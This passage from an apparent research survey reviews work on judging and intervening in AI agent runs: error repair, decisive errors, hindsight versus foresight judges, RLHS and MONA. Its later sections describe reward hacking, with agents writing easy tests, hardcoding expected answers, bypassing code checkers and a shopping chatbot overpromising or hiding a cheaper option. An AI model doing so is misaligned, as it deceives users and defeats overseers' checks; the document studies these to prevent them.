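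Fan and colleagues also tested whether the rule for errors helps a judge choose among eight finished attempts at the same GAIA task. With the rule, attempts picked by DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode succeeded 64.2% of the time, against 50.9% when it judged every step separately. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the figures were 58.5% and 52.8%. With DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning, the rule lowered the success rate from 52.8% to 49.1%. The percentages imply a test of 53 tasks, so these differences amount to seven, three and two tasks. The researchers suggest that the rule helps only judges that can tell which steps an error affects, which is plausible, but the test is too small to establish it.

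### How often agents repair their errors

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, recorded separately when an error occurred, when the agent noticed it and when the agent resolved it. They studied 1,259 runs in which agents operated desktop programs or websites. Two language models drafted the annotations independently, and three researchers checked every one. An error counted as repaired if the agent resolved it without outside help, even if the task later failed for another reason.

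The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors. They repaired 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks from the OSWorld test and 32.8% in web tasks. Repairs took a median of two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, and the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. The repair rate also depended on the agent. On desktop tasks where all three agents made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 52.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.4%. A rater who doesn't know which agent made an error therefore lacks important information about what will follow.

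Repair is also an imperfect guide to whether the task succeeds. Among runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they repaired every error the annotators had found, 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. The successes without repairs show that at least some errors did not prevent success. The similar results for partial repair and no repair are weak evidence about the benefit of a repair, because a partly repaired run must contain at least two errors, while a run without repairs may contain only one.

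Duan and colleagues also report that agents learn from their repairs during a run. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Learning could explain this difference, but so could the fact that some types of error are easier to fix, since an agent that has just repaired an error is more likely to have made one of an easy type. Comparing first and second errors within each type would help distinguish these explanations.

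An error near the end of a run leaves the agent less time for a repair. Each error was also followed by only one continuation, so its label partly reflects chance. ReCoF, a prediction method developed by Duan and colleagues, reduces this problem by learning from many runs. It uses the task and up to five steps ending with the error to predict whether the agent will repair it. On 238 test errors, it identified between 59% and 75% of the unrepaired ones, depending on the agent. These predictions approximate the expected continuation, which a monitor needs to decide whether to step in.

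### The cost of interrupting

Suppose a monitor detects every error in desktop tasks as soon as it occurs. If it intervenes immediately, about 55% of its interventions will be for errors the agent would have repaired. If it waits two steps, the agent will already have made at least half of those repairs, and the share of unnecessary interventions will fall to about 38% or less. Waiting is worthwhile if the damage from an unrepaired error grows slowly. Duan and colleagues did not intervene in any runs, so we can't tell from their data how much an early interruption disturbs the agent or how much harm a late one allows.

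Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured the effect of interrupting. They trained a small critic model to predict from an unfinished run whether the agent would fail. It separated failing from successful runs well, with an AUROC of 0.94. This means that, given a step from each kind of run, the critic rated the failing one as riskier 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its context. The researchers tested both methods with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. The table shows each agent's success rate alone and with the best of these four variants:

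| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Interventions never improved results on HotPotQA or GAIA, even though the table shows the most favourable variant. They helped a little on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. To explain the pattern, let *p* be the agent's failure rate without help, *r* the share of failures that intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is then

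$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

This is positive only if *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot with Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than about 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points.

The values of *r* and *d* partly reflect chance. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time, half of its successful runs would fail when repeated, so *d* would be 50% even if the intervention did nothing. The net change in success is still a fair measure, but a high *d* doesn't by itself show that the interventions caused the failures. MiniMax-M2.1's fall from 64.0% to 38.5% is much too large to attribute to chance.

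The formula also applies to a single error if *p* is the chance that the agent won't repair it. For desktop tasks, *p* averages about 45%, so the rate at which an intervention rescues unrepaired errors has to be at least 1.2 times the rate at which it spoils repairs. A critic that only predicts failure provides one of the three quantities the formula needs. The other two depend on how the particular agent responds to interruptions, which is why even an accurate critic can make an agent worse.

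Interventions may work better on tasks that an agent has already failed, because there are fewer successes to disrupt. *AgentTether* (2026) compared giving the agent guidance after a failed run with adding checks during the next attempt. In a banking test, the agent solved 13 tasks only with the checks and three only without them. The checks made almost no difference in retail and airline tests.

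People also disagree about when to step in. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three annotators marked where they would interrupt one coding run of 56 actions. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.047, and they never all marked the same action. The agent eventually fixed the bug without help, so it may not have needed an interruption. A single run can't establish how much people generally disagree, but it shows why one person's marks are a weak standard for testing a monitor.

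### When a failed run goes wrong

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which coding agents can no longer save a run. They analysed 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks, and 1,184 of those runs failed. For each failed run, they marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent no longer recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. A language model drafted the annotations, then two people reviewed each failed run and made the final decisions, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.94.

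The median decisive error came at step 7, the median point of no recovery around step 12, and the median first visible sign around step 16. Half of the failed runs lasted at least 27 steps, so many continued long after the decisive error. Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was only one step. The gap was at most two steps in 56% of the failed runs, so a monitor that waited two steps for the agent to repair its error would often act after the point of no recovery.

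Intervening after the point of no recovery may still help. Zhao and colleagues stress that "unrecoverable" means only that they observed no recovery. In one run, an agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2, but the command failed without an error message, and the agent built a website in the wrong directory. The annotators placed the point of no recovery at step 6, and the first error message appeared at step 23. A competent programmer could still have moved the pages into the repository at step 23. The annotators' judgement describes what the agent went on to do, so a monitor that can call for help also has to consider what someone else could do.

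Mistakes were also common in successful runs, 71% of which contained at least one error that the agent repaired. Successful repairs took a median of five steps, while failed attempts took 12. Zhao and colleagues recommend limiting how long an agent keeps trying. However, these medians don't show how likely a repair is to succeed after five steps, and Duan and colleagues observed some late repairs that succeeded.

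The agents received visible error signals in about three-quarters of both successful and failed runs. In 92% of successful runs they responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs. This difference is partly a result of how response was measured, because agents in failed runs often had only a few steps to respond before recovery was ruled out, while agents in successful runs had until the end.

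Predicting these hindsight labels during a run is difficult. Zhao and colleagues gave a language model only the beginning of each run and asked whether the agent had passed the point of no recovery. Its positive answers were correct 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of the failures, even when given the task's main requirements. Half of its correct warnings came at or after the point of no recovery. Such a monitor could save computing time by ending hopeless runs, but it would rarely give a warning early enough for the agent to repair the error.

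### Finding the decisive error

A developer needs an exact definition of the decisive error to locate it automatically. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adopts one from earlier work, in which an error is decisive if replacing the mistaken action with a correct one, and letting the rest of the run "unfold correctly", would have turned the failure into a success. *TRAJDEBUG* looks for the earliest such error.

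Taken literally, this definition doesn't exclude repaired errors, because it assumes that the agent continues well after the correction. Suppose an agent misreads a date at step 3, corrects it at step 5 and then deletes an essential file at step 10. Replacing step 3 and letting everything after it go right would produce a success, so step 3 would be the earliest decisive error. The annotation guidelines avoid this with a separate instruction not to choose mistakes that the agent later corrected. Annotators therefore assume an ideal continuation when judging whether correcting a step would lead to success, but use the observed continuation to exclude repaired errors. Replacing the step and having the agent finish the task many times would measure the error's effect given how the agent can be expected to continue, but the annotators did not rerun anything.

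Excluding repaired errors matters because failed runs contain many of them. In 50 failed runs, annotators found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run. The agents repaired 61.9% of the errors other than the 50 decisive ones. Another 31.4% continued to affect later steps, and 6.6% went unrepaired but had no effect. The annotators had difficulty with these judgements, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.538 on whether a step was an error and only 0.378 on what became of the error afterwards.

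For their larger benchmark, Qi and colleagues collected 486 failed runs from τ²-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long coding tasks. Annotators agreed much better on the decisive step, with kappas of 0.91 and 0.67, but they saw suggestions from three language models and details of why each run had failed. The researchers also removed 24 of the original 110 coding runs because no two of the three annotators chose the same step. They calculated the coding kappa only for the rest, so it overstates how well people agree on coding runs in general.

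TrajDebug, an error-detection method, first searches for errors that it can support with quotations from the run. It then groups repeated signs of the same error and checks whether the agent resolved it and whether it had lasting consequences. A resolved error stays on the list if fixing it took more than half of the run. Finally, a language model chooses the decisive error from those that remain. In one example, an airline customer wants to upgrade a flight on a $200 budget. At step 13, the agent leaves an insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25, it offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline requires the same cabin class for the whole reservation. Several payments then fail, and the agent transfers the customer to a person. TrajDebug and the human annotators both chose step 25, because the payment problems followed from an upgrade that was never possible.

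Across seven sets of failed runs, TrajDebug found the exact step 34.1% of the time, compared with 25.7% for the same language model with a simple prompt and 31.3% for the best of seven models prompted that way. On the long coding runs, its accuracy was only 24.4%. With accuracy this low, developers should check the chosen step before using it to assign blame.

A diagnosis can help an agent even when the diagnosis is slightly wrong about the step. Qi and colleagues gave an agent TrajDebug's feedback on its failed attempts and let it try those tasks again. The average success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9%, compared with 87.3% for feedback from a simple prompt. The researchers didn't test a retry without feedback, so part of both gains may come from the second attempt itself. Their second experiment avoids this problem by applying feedback from earlier failures to new tasks. In that experiment,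 TrajDebug's feedback raised the average success rate by 5.7 percentage points, or ten more solved tasks out of 176.

### Rewinding to before the error

Once a developer has an estimate of where the error occurred, the agent can resume from an earlier state. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps on desktop tasks that the agent EvoCUA-32B had failed. They restored the computer to its initial state, to the step just before the estimated error, to a random earlier step or to a step chosen by a language model. The agent then made up to five attempts from there. Every later starting point led to more successes than a full restart, and the advantage was largest when the agent had few attempts. Even a random earlier step was better than starting over, so a developer can benefit from rewinding without knowing exactly where the error occurred.

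Agents rarely restore an earlier state themselves. To test this, Bang and colleagues replayed successful runs repeatedly and kept only those that succeeded every time. They then stopped a run partway, led the agent off course and gave it a few steps to return to the earlier state. Finally, they replayed the remaining actions of the original run. The agent passed if these actions still completed the task and the restored screen matched the original. The replay can reveal hidden damage, such as a changed settings file, that a rater who looks only at the screen would miss.

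Agents did better by an average of 17.9 percentage points when they were explicitly asked to return to the earlier state. Without such a request, EvoCUA-32B succeeded less than 1% of the time. These results are consistent with the high repair rates that Duan and colleagues found, because an agent can repair an error without returning to an earlier state. For example, an agent that has saved a document under the wrong name can rename it. However, a repair that looks complete to an annotator may leave damage that becomes apparent only later.

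Letting agents restore earlier states during normal tasks changed their success rates only slightly. With the same recovery method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 70.3% to 71.8% and Qwen3.5-9B from 38.8% to 41.6%, while EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each figure averages only two test runs, and the differences are often no larger than the variation between runs. The results suggest that asking an agent to undo its errors can lower its success rate when it is bad at undoing them. An agent that failed to restore the earlier state and did not detect the failure sometimes continued as if a closed menu were still open.

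### Whether a repaired error still counts

In training, a repaired error should still be penalized in proportion to how much it lowered the agent's chance of success. Suppose that chance is 80%, an error lowers it to 65%, and the repair raises it to 78%. The error has an advantage of −0.15 and the repair has an advantage of +0.13. The agent learns to avoid the error and to repair it if it happens, and the two advantages sum to −0.02, the net change in its chance of success. If the developer removed the error's penalty because the agent recovered, but still rewarded the repair, the agent could increase its reward by making mistakes and fixing them.

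Adding up AgentProcessBench labels as rewards could create a mild version of this problem. In the Lyon example, finding the right room directly would earn +1. Choosing the wrong room, noticing the mistake and then choosing the right room in separate steps would earn −1 + 1 + 1, which is also +1, so the agent would lose no reward for the mistake. Fan and colleagues designed the labels mainly to test judges, and a developer who wants to reward steps should first replace the labels with estimates of how much each step changed the chance of success.

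A monitor should decide whether to intervene based on how often the agent repairs that kind of error and what happens when it doesn't. If an agent notices a wrong menu choice nine times in ten, the monitor should usually let it continue. Even at the same rate, the monitor should step in before a bank transfer to the wrong recipient, because a transfer the agent fails to catch may be impossible to undo. Developers can estimate these rates if the log records each error and its repair separately. Omitting repaired errors makes the agent look more careful than it is.

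Whether a repaired error should be blamed depends on what the rater wants to find out. It normally doesn't explain why a run failed, unless the repair used up time or money the agent needed later. But if the rater is measuring the agent's reliability, the error counts even when the task succeeds. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tests how agents recover from errors while using several tools in parallel. GPT-4o completed 92% of the easier tasks but scored only 51 out of 100 for its planning, diagnosis and repair. Some errors also cause harm that no later step removes. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, asks them to delete it and then sends it to the right person, it has completed the task but has still disclosed the file.

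## Showing an AI judge the prefix or the whole run

People who label agent runs usually read each run to the end, so their labels mix foresight with hindsight. A developer can separate the two by having an AI judge score the same step twice, once from the prefix and once from the whole run. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* and also varied the question, asking the judge either whether the task would succeed after the step or whether the step had helped.

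Their main judge, JEV, is a decision model, which answers a question with a choice or a score between 0 and 1 instead of writing text. This makes it fast and cheap enough to score every action of every training run. They also tested two other decision models and two general language models, one of them in two ways.

### A mug that needs heating first

Some ALFWorld tasks have two parts that the agent must do in order, such as heating a mug and then putting it in a cabinet. An agent standing at the cabinet with a cold mug can put it away in one action, but the better move is to walk to the microwave, even though this completes neither part of the task.

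JEV is bad at such tasks when it chooses the actions. It completed 70.8% of the tasks that involve placing two objects in any order, but only 14.7% of those in which it first had to clean, heat or cool an object. Liu and colleagues collected 116 states in which the agent had reached the destination before making the required change. JEV gave 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down and 14.6% to steps towards the change. When they removed the placement from the goal, the probability of those steps rose to 77.6%. JEV can evidently identify the steps, but gives them less probability when the goal also includes the easier placement.

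JEV has the same weakness as a judge if it sees only the prefix. In one run, the agent put the cold mug in the cabinet, took it out again, heated it and put it back. JEV scored how much each step had helped:

| Step | Action | Prefix | Prefix and immediate result | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Looks around a second time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 6 | Puts the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
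| 7 | Takes the mug out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 | Goes to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Opens the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 10 | Heats the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Given only the prefix, JEV scored opening the microwave no higher than looking around twice. Adding the immediate result didn't help, because it showed only an open microwave. The score rose once the input also included the agent heating the mug. Even with the whole run, JEV scored the premature placement, which the agent had to undo, higher than the walk to the microwave.

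Across the runs that continued from the 116 states, JEV's mean score for the first action rose from 0.41 with the prefix to 0.59 with the whole run. The other models' scores rose too. But Liu and colleagues included only successful continuations, so a judge that raised every score after seeing that a run succeeded would produce the same result. This doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because in the mug run the three microwave steps gained 0.37 on average, while the other nine gained only 0.03. Scoring failed continuations as well would be a better test.

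Liu and colleagues also took 167 of these runs, with 2,849 actions in total, and ranked the actions within each run by score. Showing JEV the whole run moved an action by 3.30 positions on average. This is a large change, since the runs averaged 17 actions and shuffling them at random would move each action by about 5.7 positions. The immediate result alone moved actions by 1.95 positions. These figures don't measure whether the rankings improved.

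### Whether the task succeeds and whether the step helped

To check accuracy, Liu and colleagues used the game's recorded states to identify two kinds of action. Milestones achieve part of the goal, while no-ops change nothing and reveal nothing new. JEV then scored the actions in 462 runs, seeing each run in full:

| Question | Milestones | Other actions | No-ops | Average gap between milestones and no-ops in a run |
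|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed? | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.577 | 0.05 |
| Did the action help? | 0.659 | 0.440 | 0.298 | 0.36 |

The success question hardly separates useful steps from useless ones because every step in a run has the same outcome. If *R* is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, the correct answers are

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{prefix up to step } t) = Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) \qquad\qquad P(\text{success} \mid \text{whole run}) = R$$

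The first probability changes from step to step, but the second stays the same. JEV's scores weren't exactly equal within a run, partly because the researchers had hidden the success labels, so JEV had to infer the outcome.

The answer to the contribution question can differ between actions in the same run. Liu and colleagues also told the judge to count useful progress even if the run later failed, and not to treat a needless detour as useful just because the run later succeeded. The judge is supposed to use later steps as evidence about an action without judging the action by how the run ended.

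### Training on the judge's scores

Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They used GRPO, a training method that has the agent attempt each task several times and credits every action in an attempt with how far its result exceeded the group's average. To this credit they added the judge's score *s*, measured from its average *s̄* over all actions in the group:

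$$A_{i,t} = A^{\text{out}}_{i,t} + 0.5\,(s_{i,t} - \bar{s})$$

Here *i* is the attempt and *t* the step. The trained agents had these success rates:

| What the judge saw | Question | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge, outcome only | None | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Prefix | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Prefix | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole run | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
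| Whole run | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

If the judge sees the whole run and answers the success question perfectly, the added term only repeats the outcome reward. This fits the 69.3% on ALFWorld. But on WebShop, the same setting beat outcome-only training by 11.5 points, which a repeated reward wouldn't explain. Liu and colleagues took the outcome-only results from another paper, so other training differences may account for part of the gains. Comparisons among the four judge settings are more reliable.

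Among those four, seeing the whole run helped most clearly when JEV judged contributions. Asking the success question with only the prefix, a foresight judgement, came within 3.9 points of the best result on ALFWorld, or five or six of the 140 test tasks. The researchers tested each trained agent three times, but this doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

The results on the ordered tasks are stronger evidence that hindsight helped for the proposed reason. The agent completed 86.8% of them when trained with the best setting, at least 6.9 points more than with any other. JEV itself had completed 14.7%, so a judge doesn't have to be good at a task to help train an agent on it.

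The best setting also helped a model with 7 billion parameters, which reached 83.8% on ALFWorld and 73.6% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% with outcome training. The comparison of all four settings covers only the smaller model. Both environments are text-based, with at most 30 actions per run. In a coding task with hundreds of actions, the judge would have to trace much longer chains of consequences. A monitor that must approve an action before the agent takes it can't use the best setting.

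### Luck and the options not taken

Suppose a customer with two orders asks for a refund, and the agent guesses which order is meant instead of asking. It guesses right and the customer is satisfied. The guess helped, so a judge that accurately scores contributions should score it highly, but it was a poor decision because it had a 50% chance of being wrong. Psychologists use the term "outcome bias" for the tendency to rate a decision by its result. The run also doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had asked.

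Luck can average out over many runs. If the judge gives a right guess 0.9 and a wrong guess 0.1, and half the guesses are right, guessing averages 0.5. Asking scores 0.9 every time, so the agent learns to ask. This fails if the judge sees only successful runs, because the wrong guesses are missing and guessing also scores 0.9. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, trained a judge on labelled steps from successful runs only, so their labels may overrate risky steps that happened to work.

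A judge can also trust a reported result over evidence it has gathered itself. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge checked a database and found strong evidence that the agent had completed its task. It still deferred to an expert's supposed finding that the agent had failed, and gave a verdict of failure with a confidence of 0.7. The verdict concerned a whole run, but a judge that scores single steps could defer to a known ending in the same way.

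Judging actions in hindsight can also train an agent to act on information it won't have. If a mug turns out to be in the third of ten identical cabinets, opening that cabinet first looks excellent, although the agent had no reason to choose it. *What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared five sources of feedback for training agents, including the immediate response to an action, the rest of the run and a successful run of the same task. Longer or more privileged information did not train agents best. Relevant feedback worked better when the researchers attached it to meaningful changes of state.

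Their method, SERL, limits the influence of hindsight. A copy of the model sees the feedback and recalculates how likely each part of the chosen action would have been. If Δ is the resulting change in log-probability, the method multiplies the usual training credit for that part by

$$w = \text{clip}\left(e^{\,\text{sgn}(A)\,\Delta},\; w_{\min},\; w_{\max}\right)$$

where *A* is the credit from the task's outcome. The weight *w* is always positive, so feedback can make this update larger or smaller but can't reverse it. The method also trains the agent to imitate the copy's actions to a small degree. With immediate feedback only, SERL reached 90.0% on ALFWorld and 80.1% on WebShop, compared with 75.3% and 64.1% for GRPO. Liu and colleagues did not train with immediate feedback alone, so their results don't show how much of the later run a judge needs.

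Comparing two runs of the same task shows at least one other way the task could have gone. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, had a language model compare successful and failed runs to find where they diverged. The model then described the danger at that step in general terms, using only what the agent had observed by then. A model trained on these descriptions warned an agent before it acted, which raised the agent's success rate from 54.6% to 71.4% in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, and from 72.7% to 75.0% on web tasks. Further training on the agent's actual results raised these rates to 78.9% and 80.4%.

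### Customers who learn what they bought

A rater's foresight is unreliable when the agent being judged can influence it. A shopping chatbot that overpromises, for example, can earn a good rating before the customer finds out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore show the rater a simulated outcome before collecting a rating. Their method rates whole conversations, but the same choice between foresight and hindsight arises when rating individual steps.

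In the main experiment, a simulated customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and wants the cheapest one. The chatbot knows the features of three products, and the customer has to ask about them. After the conversation, the customer buys a product or leaves. In ordinary training, the rater then compares two chatbots' conversations, but in RLHS the rater first learns whether the product has the required feature. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played both the customer and the rater.

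The researchers scored each decision from the customer's point of view. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product without the feature scored −1, and buying one with the feature scored the lowest price for such a product divided by the price paid. A chatbot based on Llama 2 and trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' decisions scored −0.71. Training with simulated outcomes instead gave an average satisfaction of 0.41 and a decision score of +0.18.

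Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots based on Llama 3:

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score of the customer's decision | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first. The difference appeared only when they learned what they had bought, so collecting more immediate ratings would not have revealed it.

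The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, because the chatbot's claims can't change it. When the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, decisions still scored +0.12. But the simulation has to run long enough to include the important consequences. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts 90% as much as the one before, Liang and colleagues' bound on the error from stopping early is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty.

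This task favours hindsight because luck plays little part in it. A chosen television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, so one simulated outcome is enough. For a gamble like the risky action in the two-choice task, a rater would need to see several simulated outcomes.

A rater who sees how the chosen product turned out also learns nothing about the other two. In one failure Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes named a $950 model as the only suitable one and didn't mention a suitable model for $770. The purchase met the requirement, so the rater had no reason to object, although the decision scored 0.81 instead of 1. Similarly, customers in the human study who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't discover that the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. If agents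 can manipulate the outcomes, showing those outcomes to the rater can make matters worse.

### Telling the judge what to assume

A developer can keep later events from influencing a rating by withholding them from the judge or telling it to ignore them. Fan and colleagues showed their judges the whole run and told them to avoid hindsight. The step judge in *Counsel* (2026) receives only the information the agent had when it acted, which is safer because the judge can't use later events it hasn't seen.

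Sun and colleagues use both methods. An annotator that had read the whole run produced the training labels, and their judge learned to predict those labels from the prefix, which is the history and the action the agent is about to take. For command-line tasks, they instruct the judge not to assume the action's output, its later consequences or the result of the final test. The judge labels each action critical, exploratory or noisy, and noisy actions are rewritten before the agent carries them out. The trained judge had a macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives the three labels equal weight) of 70.5%, compared with 59.9% for the best general model.

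These instructions exclude later evidence but don't specify who will carry out the later steps. An action counts as critical if it is on a direct path to a correct final state. A judge could therefore act as if the optimal continuation would follow, and call the first step of an excellent plan critical even though the agent will never finish it.

Liu and colleagues' success question does specify the continuation. They asked for the probability of finishing within the remaining steps if the agent takes the action and "the same agent policy then continues". A judge that sees only the prefix must therefore estimate the action value under the expected continuation. It still has to infer the agent's ability from the prefix, which shows little early in a run. A developer could also give the judge the agent's measured success rate on similar tasks.

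The same wording produced the nearly equal scores on ALFWorld when the judge could see the whole run. A prompt for foresight ratings therefore needs to limit the evidence and state which agent continues the run. It could ask the judge to use only the events up to step 12 and estimate how often this agent would finish the task from there.

### Comparing each faulty run with its clean original

Whether a judge sees the prefix or the whole run matters only if the judge responds to what the agent did. Developers often test this with recall, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags. A judge that flags every run has perfect recall, so *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compares each faulty run with a clean one.

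The test uses a simulated customer-service desk, where a script handles refund requests correctly. A program changes one step of a correct run, for example by skipping the eligibility check, and replays the rest. The result is a faulty run with a known error and a clean original. The measure, paired discrimination, is

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their clean originals flagged}$$

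A judge that can't distinguish the two scores 0. Mohammadi tested judges on 300 faulty and 100 clean runs:

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, sees only the request and final reply | 61.3% | 33% | +0.16 |
| 14 billion parameters, checks every step | 85.7% | 0% | +0.83 |
| 8 billion parameters, checks every step | 99.0% | 100% | −0.01 |

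Δ isn't exactly the difference between the other columns, because some clean runs served as the original for several faulty runs and others for none. The smallest judge had the highest recall but couldn't distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged, so the judge that saw only the request and reply received identical text for the faulty run and its original. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, and flagged their originals equally often.

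Mohammadi also varied what the larger judge saw and what it had to do. For faults that left the reply unchanged, Δ was +1.00 when the judge saw every step and had to check each one, but +0.69 when it saw every step and only had to judge the reply. As in the experiment with JEV, showing the judge more was not enough without also asking it the right question.

Even the judge that checked every step often missed false promises in the reply. The program added one of four invented sentences, and the judge caught the one about a voucher all eight times but the other three in only one of 42 cases. It also did worse on natural errors than on inserted ones. When a language model handled 60 requests itself, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. In a rerun, the step-checking judge flagged six of them, whereas it had caught 44 of the 50 early stops that the program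 had inserted.

A developer could adapt the paired test to measure outcome bias in step ratings. The agent continues several times from the same saved state, and the judge scores the same earlier step once with a successful ending and once with a failed one. A judge meant to rate decisions should give the step the same score both times if the endings differ only by chance, for example because a website was offline in one of them. A lower score may be justified if the failed ending reveals a flaw that was already in the step.

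## Training on an overseer's foresight instead of outcomes

Knowing how a run ended improves a rating only if the agent can't fake the ending. A coding agent that writes its own tests can make a bad program pass them, and a rater who goes by the test results will approve of the steps that produced them. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its developer wouldn't want. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) lists several cases from the training of leading models, including some in which the model bypassed the programs meant to check its code.

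*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each action earns its immediate reward plus an estimate of its future usefulness from the overseer, the paper's term for the rater. It earns no credit for what actually follows. The method targets multi-step hacks, such as covering a camera to cheat unseen later, but does nothing about single-step hacks, such as flattering a user.

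### What the objective leaves out

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state *s<sub>i</sub>* learns to choose the action *a<sub>i</sub>* that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

MONA removes the sum of later rewards and puts the overseer's estimate in its place:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here *r<sup>I</sup>* is the immediate reward and *r<sup>A</sup>* is the approval, meaning the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects.

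Suppose an agent first writes tests and then a program that has to pass them. The overseer scores the tests only for correctness, so thorough tests and easy tests both earn 0.9. The program then earns 0.6 with thorough tests and 1.0 with easy ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, giving 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for easy ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA leaves the program's score out of the reward for the tests, so the agent gains nothing by making them easy. If the overseer gives thorough tests just 0.05 more for their usefulness, the agent learns to write those. The same bonus would not be enough in ordinary training, where thorough tests would total 1.55 and easy ones 1.9.

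Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this with a causal diagram, which shows what each action can influence. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the immediate reward, the approval, and the state that the action directly affects, but no later state or reward. It can still gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. The theorem covers only the incentives that training creates, so it doesn't rule out an agent starting a hack by accident or because of a goal it picked up in some other way.

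### Writing the tests, then the program

Farquhar and colleagues ran the coding task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 1,149 short Python problems, 500 of which they kept for evaluation. In the first step, the agent wrote ten tests. A fixed copy of the model rated each test for validity and correctness, but did not check whether the tests covered the whole problem. In the second step, the agent wrote the program. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers measured the programs' actual quality with separate high-quality tests that did not affect the reward.

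Both methods used the same ratings and differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted towards the tests that came before it. The researchers trained ten agents with each method, using different random seeds. Ordinary training led to higher measured rewards but worse programs than MONA, because the agents learned to write tests that were correct and easy to pass. The MONA agents also tried easy tests during training, so they avoided the hack despite having come across it.

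The set-up gave the ordinary agents a strong incentive to write easy tests. The reward for the program was weighted ten times as heavily as the reward for the tests, so a small rise in the share of passed tests could outweigh a large fall in test quality. The researchers also told the model to be a bad programmer, because it was already so good at such problems that training would have had little to improve. They believe this subtly affected what the agents tried and learned.

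The good results on the separate tests depended on the length penalty as well as on MONA. The penalty was 0.002 per character, so 250 extra characters lowered the reward as much as failing half the tests. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that some agents wrote programs that just listed the expected answer to each test. MONA couldn't have prevented this, since writing such a program takes a single step. But these programs are long, so the penalty outweighed the reward for passing the tests.

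### A gridworld that assumes good behaviour

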